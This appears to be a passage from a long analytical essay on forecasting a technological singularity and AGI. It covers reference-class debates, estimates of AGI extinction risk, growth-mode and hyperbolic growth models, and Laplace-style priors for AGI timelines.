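Hanson answered that people and their institutions have always improved their own ability to improve, so self-improvement was already part of the old growth process. The two were therefore arguing about how growth works, an inside-view question they had to answer to choose a reference class.

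Hanson also objected to the charge that he was trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's other arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually do this, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post.

### Several methods under one name

People use "outside view" for several different methods. Besides forecasting from a reference class, the examples that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) include extending a trend, deferring to a crowd or to experts, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

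Kokotajlo complained that other methods called "the outside view" benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. A planner who checks how late similar projects ran is using data, but someone who says a singularity is unlikely "on the outside view" may only mean that it sounds strange. He had the impression that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase involved a reference class. Someone had told him that people must rely on the outside view to understand AI take-off because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier take-offs.

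He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. By his standard, Hanson's four jumps and Yudkowsky's rival class are analogies, which are like reference classes but may have fewer cases and a looser match. They may still be useful, but the studies of students and shoppers are not evidence for them.

Dropping the phrase has a drawback, because many of the methods on the list have something in common. Hanson described inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Outside views use features that are easy to observe and whose value is widely known, while inside views depend on hidden mechanisms and longer chains of inference. A name for that difference is useful, as long as nobody treats the name as proof that a forecast is reliable.

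### How far can the answer move?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made an unusually thorough attempt to use reference classes for advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Freitas-Groff didn't estimate when a singularity would come. The question was what superhuman AGI would do, including the chance that it would cause human extinction within fifty years. Five classes gave these estimates:

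| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm done by AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

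The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. People can ignore AGI for most purposes if they think of it as one more threat, like an asteroid or a supernova, but not if they think of it as a new species.

The numbers also vary greatly within a class, depending on which animals count as the intelligent newcomers. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a figure of 50 per cent. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives about 6 per cent, and averaging over roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent.

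No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the figure from the class of earlier inventions depends heavily on the rule Freitas-Groff used for events that have never happened. The figure from product defects depends on which defects count as serious, and faulty products such as cars are a poor comparison for a machine with its own goals.

Even when the classes are combined, two standard ways of averaging give results that differ more than a hundredfold. An ordinary weighted average of the fifty-year estimates gives a 3.75 per cent chance of extinction. A geometric average, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, gives 0.03 per cent, because very low estimates pull it down much further.

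Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of the resources available to people AGI would come to control, and these estimates varied much less between classes. The weighted averages ran from 6 per cent for a more capable species to about 30 per cent for AI's projected share of the economy. So a forecaster who can't say much about extinction may still have reason to expect AI to become very powerful.

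Freitas-Groff thought the complaint about tennis was informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of the estimates suggests a reasonable range. Laying the classes side by side also shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Here, the argument for a high risk of extinction depends on the comparison with a new species. This is a good use of the table, though people are then left to disagree about how much weight each class deserves instead of about one number. Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the species class and called the results a starting point for further argument.

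Freitas-Groff also defended the general approach by arguing that people facing a new problem should use methods that have worked on problems where they could observe the results. There is good evidence of this kind for some forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes forecasting tournaments in which researchers ran a randomized trial of a one-hour course on the outside view and other techniques. But the argument raises the reference class problem again, because someone has to decide whether forecasting a singularity is similar enough to forecasting tournament events for the same methods to work.

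### Can AI be exempt from comparison?

Some writers go further than choosing a favourable class of past events and treat a singularity as certain. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the history of this attitude. Its early examples include the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A later example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who fits one accelerating curve to the history of the universe, from the first chemical structures to computers, and calls the singularity humanity's destiny.

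According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must defend three assumptions: that intelligence is possible outside biology and people can recognize it, that the long-term process of history will stay much the same, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who says AGI will inevitably transform society must be certain of all three. Fisher and Severini warn that such certainty may help to fulfil itself, because governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

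Sceptics have also been criticized for fitting a favourite curve to everything. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population, but use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent. Modis had called his figure only notional, but the error shows that assuming a limit is as risky as assuming none, unless the forecaster knows what causes the limit.

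This is a strong case against being certain of a singularity, but a much weaker one against giving it a substantial probability. Fisher and Severini accept that the arguments are "not impossible", especially in a weaker, probabilistic form. Their list of assumptions also fits Kurzweil's argument better than Good's. Kurzweil's argument requires a long trend to continue, whereas Good's requires only a machine that can design better machines, which someone could build even after decades of slow technological progress.

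AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, criticises the opposite habit of refusing every comparison. If a sceptic says that limits on computing hardware will slow self-improvement, a believer can answer that a more intelligent system will find a way around them. If the sceptic says that people have long controlled other people by force, the believer can answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. AgentMa objects that no past case can count against a future system if the believer can adjust its abilities as needed. This might explain why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk of disaster anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

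AgentMa adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, but doesn't count their successes and failures. The main example is a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Russian revolutionaries debated for years without anticipating the issues that would matter most for economic development. This is only one case, and the claim is itself an outside view without a proper reference class. AgentMa also argues that if historians still disagree about what ended slavery, nobody should expect to predict something unprecedented by reasoning alone, but people can predict something without being able to explain it, as Finney's butterfly illustrated.

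The best reply on the main point came from a reader, Vivek S, who thought that earlier technologies were a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a bad guide to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but neither had a clear mechanism for doing so. Vivek S thus identified a relevant difference between AI and earlier technologies, and specified which forecasts it affects.

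Claims that AI is different can also be tested against evidence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes the idea that AI will take decades to spread, as some earlier technologies did. People who expect slow adoption often cite cautious users, such as hospitals with tools for predicting patient outcomes. The group instead expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI spreads. Anyone can check this by tracking how quickly different organizations adopt AI. Saying "AI is different" protects a belief from evidence only when its defenders won't say what the difference is or what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

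### What makes a class legitimate?

A good reference class needs many cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. Suppose a forecasting method is badly biased, so that its probabilities are on average 20 percentage points too high. A small test might miss this by luck. For d forecasts drawn from the same population, the share of possible samples in which the average error falls short of its true value by at least ε is less than:

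exp(−dε²/2)

If the bias looks smaller than 5 points in a test, the gap ε is at least 0.15. With 500 forecasts, fewer than 0.4 per cent of samples would produce a gap this large. The limit rises to about 10 per cent with 200 forecasts and to 96 per cent with four, the number of jumps Hanson had. Passing the test with four forecasts would therefore be almost no reassurance.

Extra cases can't help if the case being forecast comes from a different population. The class therefore also needs a shared causal structure, meaning that the same process produces every case, as all baselines assume. A commenter on taw's post explained that grouping things by visible features works when it also groups them by the hidden features that determine what happens next. Late essays have similar hidden causes. The prophecies in taw's class do too, but those causes lie in the minds of the prophets and don't determine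 whether a machine can design a better machine.

The forecaster should also choose the class before knowing what answer it gives. Otherwise they can search until they find one that supports what they already believed. This is hard for a singularity, because forecasters already know that prophecies failed and that farming spread. The nearest substitute is to state a simple rule for membership and include every case that satisfies it, which leaves less room for adjusting the result. For instance, the class could be every invention that leading scientists of its day called a danger to humanity.

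None of the proposed reference classes meets all three conditions. The class taw used has many cases, but they have the wrong kind of cause. Hanson's has few cases, and the dispute is about whether they share a cause with an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's has two cases, which he chose to make a point. But Hanson was right that usefulness is a matter of degree, and a poor class can still justify a small adjustment to a forecast.

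### Forecasting without a good class

In an interview reported in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised forecasters to use more than one reference class. He said the answer is probably about right if the classes roughly agree, but the forecaster needs to think more if they disagree, as Freitas-Groff's classes for extinction clearly do.

A forecaster who needs a number anyway can average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new species is the right comparison for AGI, and a 90 per cent chance that it belongs with the other known threats. The overall probability of extinction is then:

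0.1 × 6.7% + 0.9 × 0.005% ≈ 0.67%

Nearly all of this comes from the class that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. So even a confident sceptic can't dismiss the risk by pointing to their preferred comparison, unless they also show that the alternative deserves almost no weight. The same applies to taw's success rate of zero. If taw is 90 per cent sure of that class, the remaining 10 per cent still affects the forecast.

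A geometric average with the same weights gives only about 0.01 per cent. A single estimate of zero would make this average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros before using it. When each weight is the probability that its class is the right guide, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

Kokotajlo objected that people who average inside and outside views usually pick the weights by intuition, and he denied that forecasting tournaments had shown this to be a good method. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* shows that pooling forecasts from several calibrated methods gives a calibrated set. But each method must already be calibrated, and nobody can check that for forecasts about superhuman machines. An average over doubtful reference classes is best treated as a way to keep one's opinions consistent, since it adds no new evidence.

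Another approach is to look for good reference classes for parts of the problem. In the Overcoming Bias discussion, a software architect described how engineers estimate an unfamiliar project. They divide it into pieces until some resemble past work, then estimate those pieces from the record of that work. If a piece resembles no past work and can't be divided further, they rely on the instincts of the most experienced people and add a large margin.

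For a singularity, this would mean using ordinary records to estimate how long it takes to do things like build power stations or get companies to adopt new software. Suppose those steps take five years in total, and the unfamiliar step, in which machines learn to improve themselves, takes between one and 20 years more. The whole process would then take between six and 25 years, and almost all of the uncertainty would come from the unfamiliar step. The five-year estimate depends on people continuing to build and adopt things at the usual speed, which might change if machines had already begun to improve themselves.

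## What does the history of economic growth say about a sudden acceleration?

A technological singularity would probably show up in the size of the economy, so past growth is a natural source of baselines for one. Economists have made rough estimates of world output going back a million years, and people have drawn three very different baselines from them:

| Baseline | Main evidence | Forecast for this century |
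|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Leading economies since about 1820 | World output grows by 2.5 per cent a year or less |
| Growth modes | Estimates covering two million years | A new mode may begin, in which output doubles within weeks |
| Hyperbolic growth | Estimates since 10,000 BCE | Output heads towards infinity around 2047 |

### Steady growth since 1820

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) set out the case for steady growth before arguing against relying on it. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Some other countries have grown faster for a while, but mostly by catching up with richer ones, and Japan slowed once it had caught up. World population growth is slowing too. Together, these facts suggest that growth in world output will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. At 2.5 per cent,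 output would double every 28 years and be about six times its present size in 2100.

Growth looks less steady in a wider group of countries. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, put growth in output per person at 0.8 per cent a year in 1825, 1.3 per cent in 1905 and 2.0 per cent in 1995, using samples that grew from seven countries to more than a hundred. Population growth also rose, so total output growth went from 1.3 to 3.4 per cent a year. A forecast made in 1825 that assumed a constant growth rate would have been much too low.

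Assuming a steady percentage can also be too optimistic. Growth theory usually assumes that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a constant percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by a constant amount instead. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent a year after fifty years. Professional forecasts also fit this additive pattern better than a constant percentage.

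Economists also lack a good explanation for steady growth. Horii (2023) points out in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that existing theories typically produce lasting growth only if the benefits that spill over between producers have exactly the right strength, and that detailed data don't confirm this. The economist Charles Jones proposed population growth as the underlying cause. Roodman calls this sensible, but notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at about the same pace. Without an agreed cause, forecasters can't say with much confidence what would end steady growth.

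### Growth modes

Hanson's comparison of a singularity with the start of farming and industry comes from a statistical model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted the model to economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, after replacing the oldest figures. In the model, a new mode of growth starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and total growth speeds up only once that part is large. For example, a sector that starts at a millionth of an otherwise stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years needs about 300 years to grow as large as the rest.

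Hanson tried two versions. One adds up four growing terms. The other combines three, with extra parameters that make each transition sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time with four terms | Doubling time with three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the jump resembles an earlier one | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

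Hanson preferred the three-term version and found the 58-year mode in the other hard to interpret. But both versions had an average error of less than 2 per cent, so there is little basis in the data for choosing between them. A forecaster who takes both seriously has to allow for a next doubling time anywhere from nine days to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

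When he repeated the forecast in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave the current doubling time as 15 years and expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, which is longer than the week to a month he forecast. The six-year doubling time in the earlier paper would give a range closer to his forecast.

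To estimate when the next mode might start, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, which made the next mode look overdue. Animal brains had doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and a comparison with those doublings gives a start date of around 2075 for the next mode.

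Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-term version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The four-term version's result is impressive, but industrial growth had already begun by 1900, so it doesn't show that the model can predict a new mode.

The three-term version has since predicted growth poorly. It has the industrial mode catching up with the older economy in 2020, when total output should be doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's figures include an extra allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, but the same allowance would shorten the 19 years only to about 16.

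The evidence for the hunting mode is especially weak. Hanson used an estimate by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss that about half a million humans were alive at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, and put the population at the end of the hunting era at about 4 million. But when Roodman multiplied Weiss's figures for population density and inhabited area, he got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. With the corrected figure, the population would have fallen from 9.65 million to about 4 million, so there would be no steady growth from which to measure the jump to farming. Only the jump from farming to industry would then have much support.

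### The hyperbolic equation

Hyperbolic growth needs no separate modes. It follows from one equation for output Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here a is a constant and b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate:

g = aY^b

If b is zero, the growth rate never changes. If b is −1, output rises by the same amount every year, which is the pattern Jones and colleagues found for productivity. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

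Integrating the equation from today's output, Y₀, shows what happens after t years:

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

When b is above zero, the right-hand side eventually falls to zero, and at that point Y is infinite. This happens when t equals 1/(abY₀^b). Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate g, the formula becomes:

years until output is infinite = 1/(b·g)

With growth of 3 per cent and b = 0.5, this is about 67 years. With b = 1 it is 33 years, with b = 0.1 it is 333 years, and with b = 0 the singularity never happens.

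Growth can become infinite in a finite time if each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion. With b = 0.5 and growth starting at 3 per cent, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, the next 9.8, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes 67 years in total.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fitted the equation to historical data and found b between 0.5 and 0.75. It reports that an economy growing at 1 per cent a year would diverge after about 200 years, which is what the formula gives for b = 0.5.

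### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth begins with the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, unlike a loaf of bread. Every farmer can copy a better plough, for example. If the numbers of people, fields and tools all double, output doubles even with no new ideas. But twice as many people will also have more ideas, so output more than doubles.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled the loop behind von Foerster's curve, in which extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas. He usually assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, so he could use population as a measure of output. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated b at 1.22 from population figures up to 1960. Von Foerster's 1960 equation, N = C/(T − t), is the case where b is 1.

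The loop broke when families began having fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from almost five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in 2015–20. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* explains that extra output now mainly raised living standards instead of adding potential inventors. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about this change in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*.

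Population growth fell behind von Foerster's equation long before total population did, so anyone who checked only the total would have learned of the failure decades late. Growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The equation required only 1/(T − t), or about 1.6 per cent, at the time. In 1987 the total was still high enough for Stuart Umpleby to publish an article in Science called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But with about forty years left, the equation now required growth of 2.5 per cent, which the actual rate had never reached. The total fell behind only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

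Von Foerster's equation predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Estimates in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* put the population at about 8.3 billion in July of that year, and the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster didn't literally expect an infinite population, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the equation came out, but the equation failed even as an ordinary forecast.

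### Roodman's simulations

Most people who fitted hyperbolic curves treated departures from the curve as errors to be averaged away. Roodman instead added a random shock to growth at every moment. An early plague, for example, might delay an invention and everything that depends on it. His model therefore gives a range of possible histories and a probability for each date.

The model's estimate of b, when fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10^69. That chance is calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct, so a forecaster who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the equation is wrong can ignore the figure.

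The date also assumes faster growth than actually occurred. In the simple formula with b at 0.55, output becomes infinite 28 years after 2019 only if it was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Output had grown by about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000, and using that rate moves the date to the late 2060s.

The forecast date has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's model gave a median date of 2031. Adding 19 years of data moved that date 16 years later, to 2047. We would expect this if growth were no longer accelerating but acceleration were still built into the model.

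When Roodman changed the ancient figures by as much as their estimated uncertainty, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Fitting the model to world population alone gave 2175. A version fitted to output per person in France failed badly, with the typical simulated history reaching infinity by 6600 BCE. When he started the world output model in 1 million BCE, about 98 per cent of simulated histories never took off.

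He also found a pattern in the model's errors. During the Industrial Revolution, output was higher than the model predicted, and since 1960 it has fallen steadily further behind the predictions. The model captures the overall rise in growth rates but misses changes that last for decades, which matter most for a forecast of this century.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability, which could also turn growth into collapse. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output began to explode as before, then fell quickly to zero when the resources ran out.

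### How much does the ancient data show?

The date at which past growth implies infinite output depends on which period is used. When AI Impacts fitted different periods, extrapolating growth from about the year 0 to 500 gave a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gave about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century. Roodman also refitted his model using only the data before each date, and for dates before about 1500 it often gave no stable answer. These results are less consistent than Alexander suggested when he wrote that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output in the early twenty-first century.

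Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, made the more basic objection that most of the figures for early growth are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Most of the archaeological evidence he examined didn't clearly show hyperbolic growth, and the best-supported data weakly contradicted it. The growth rate certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thought a single change of pace explained this at least as well as a trend stretching back thousands of years.

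Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the post that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. If the population estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration could disappear. But he still preferred continuous acceleration, because it has fewer adjustable parameters than a series of modes and because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better. The difference in parameters helps to explain why Hanson's best hyperbolic curve missed the data by 10 per cent on average, far more than his modes did. Each of his mode models had eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbolic curve needs only two or three.

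In another reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that the post mostly tested whether b equals 1. Any value above zero eventually leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule one out. He accepted that growth might speed up in episodes, and that all of them might be in the past, but added that a series of jumps can also end in a singularity. If each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next would be over within a year or so and the one after that within days.

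Garfinkel's critique leaves little basis for predicting a date from ancient growth. Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky still thought in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. Ambiguous data don't favour steady growth either. Both sides accept that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, so at least one large acceleration has happened in the period with usable records, but a single case is very little evidence of how often growth rates change.

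### Could AI restart the loop?

People stopped turning extra output into more inventors, but companies could do so if AI can do research. A company could spend its income on more computers and run more copies of the AI on them. Those copies would produce more ideas, which would raise output, and the extra income could be spent on more copies.

In Roodman's growth models, steady growth is possible if at least one important input, such as labour, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. If output affects every input, the economy almost always either shrinks or accelerates. Machines that replace human workers would make labour depend on output too, because the economy could use some of its output to build more of them.

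In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave three reasons why this would speed up growth. Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would begin to fall at that rate. And heavier use of computers would make them improve faster. None of this requires machines to be more intelligent than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap labour would affect almost everything. By contrast, he expected even advanced nanotechnology to do little more than lower the cost of manufacturing equipment, which accounted for less than a tenth of American output.

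One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that the returns to research have fallen over the last century. Roodman adapted their figures for the United States. His result implies that each time technology doubles, research spending must rise about 16-fold to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Whether an economy can afford this depends on how much its output rises when technology doubles. In a simplified version of Roodman's model, some inputs, such as land, are fixed and have a weight f in production. All the others grow in step with output. With the units chosen so that the constants drop out, and A standing for technology:

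Y = A × Y^(1−f), so Y = A^(1/f)

In Roodman's example f is 0.1, so when technology doubles, output can eventually rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. That is far more than the factor of 16 needed to keep growth from slowing, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. Growth slows down if f is above 0.25. At f = 0.3, for example, output rises only about tenfold.

If the number of workers is fixed and labour has a weight of two-thirds, output rises less than threefold each time technology doubles, which is far too little for hyperbolic growth. AI could cause hyperbolic growth if it replaced enough labour to bring the total weight of all fixed inputs below about a quarter. Automating half of all work would not be enough, because the remaining human labour would still have a weight of one-third. These numbers depend on Bloom's estimates and on the form of the equation,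 but they show that a great deal of automation could happen without hyperbolic growth.

The equation also assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which isn't always true. Hanson argued in 1998 that production needs many things at once, including land, energy, skilled people, distribution and regulatory approval, and that whichever improves most slowly will hold back the rest. Even free electricity would make little difference at first, because customers pay mostly for its delivery. He concluded that a technology would have to improve nearly all forms of capital to cause very fast growth, and that none had yet done so.

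If a project consists of ten equally long stages, one after another, and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole project becomes only ten times faster. To speed it up 60-fold, the lower end of Hanson's range for the next growth mode, machines would have to eliminate more than 98 per cent of the time it originally took.

Hanson thought that many technologies together might gradually overcome bottlenecks and allow very fast growth, though he wrote that this didn't seem easy. The share of capital devoted to making more capital had been rising for two centuries, and he considered it possible, but not obvious, that very fast growth would follow around 2150 if this trend continued. With his 2008 argument about machine labour, he in effect answered his own challenge, because labour is an input to nearly everything. The argument is less convincing for land, regulation and experiments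 that take a fixed amount of time.

People might see an acceleration coming by looking for a part of the economy growing much faster than the rest. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals was doubling about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. Total output would show the acceleration only a few years ahead, but the sector's growth would be visible much earlier. But most sectors that start like this slow down before they transform the economy, so fast growth in one of them is weak evidence on its own.

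### Can steady growth continue?

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky argued that even today's growth is too fast to last. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support about three economies as large as today's. People can create more value without using more matter, but it is very hard to believe they could do so to that extent.

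A forecast that the growth rate will stay the same for thousands of years is therefore a strong claim, although it sounds cautious. Growth has also been this fast for only about two centuries, less than 2 per cent of the time since farming began, so treating today's pace as normal means ignoring nearly all of the record.

The argument is much less informative about this century. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending before 2100 would be only about 0.9 per cent. Growth could reach physical or economic limits much sooner, which would raise the chance, but those limits would slow growth. The argument gives no reason to expect an acceleration rather than a gradual decline, and falling birth rates point towards a decline unless machines take over the work of finding new ideas.

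Roodman suggested keeping the conventional forecast but giving his hyperbolic model a small weight. If a forecaster gives the model a 5 per cent chance of being right, its median date of 2047 implies a 2.5 per cent chance of an explosion by then, even if the conventional forecast allows for none. The same weight makes expected future output infinite, because output can become infinite in the model. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the expected value is useless for planning, but the 2.5 per cent chance is still a usable forecast if the forecaster can justify the weight.

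## How can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

A forecaster who gives Roodman's hyperbolic model a 5 per cent weight needs a basis for that figure. Nobody has built AGI and no singularity has occurred, so the ordinary base rate is zero. Using that rate as the forecast would rule out anything that has never happened before. Some methods can derive a probability above zero from a record of only failures. For AGI by 2100, they give answers from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, mostly because people can count the failures in different ways.

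### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials with the same result, the chance that the next one will differ is 1/(n + 2), as if the observer had started with two imaginary trials, one a success and one a failure.

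For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. The chance that the next m trials will all fail too is:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore:

m/(n + m + 1)

Most people date the field of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a failed trial gives 70 failures by the end of 2026, with 74 more trials by the end of 2100. The rule then gives a 74/145, or 51 per cent, probability of success by that date.

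But someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilization began, about 10,000 years ago. If each of those years counts as a failure, the same rule gives 74/10,075, or 0.7 per cent.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out two other faults in the rule. First, anyone who had used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Second, the ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

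The length of a trial matters less as failures accumulate. With monthly trials, the forecast for 2100 is still 51 per cent. The generous start also matters less, but its effect lasts much longer if success was always likely to take centuries.

The same fault undermines the popular rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last far longer.

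### A less generous start

A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a particular body of evidence into account. Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but chose the chance of success in the first trial by looking at other technologies, and called the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial chance is 1/N, the chance of success within m trials, after n failures, becomes:

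m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred 300, which gives a probability of 74/443, or about 17 per cent, for AGI by 2100. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He based his choice of N on four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | Between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50, with a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 |
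| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thought they were the class least like AGI. The class he thought most relevant rests on a list of 11 research efforts that took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so he had to guess how much to allow for the failures missing from the list. He thought any first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable, which gives a forecast for 2100 of between 6 and 30 per cent.

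A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model by the research group Epoch AI, called the model "useless" because there was no clear first trial to which anyone could give a sensible probability. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but people can debate the same assumption without picturing a first trial. Giving AGI a 1 in 300 chance in the first year is equivalent to thinking in 1956 that it had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

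In the model, people also learn little from the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI very unlikely this century can't conclude that from the failures since 1956, and must have thought it would be extremely hard from the start.

Counting failures from much earlier shouldn't lower the probability as far as 0.7 per cent. A year in the Bronze Age contained very little technological progress, so it shouldn't count as a full trial. Davidson weighted the years since 5000 BCE by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that those before 1956 were worth only 139 to 220 modern years. With these weights, even Laplace's rule gives a 20 to 26 per cent probability of AGI by 2100.

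### Counting effort instead of years

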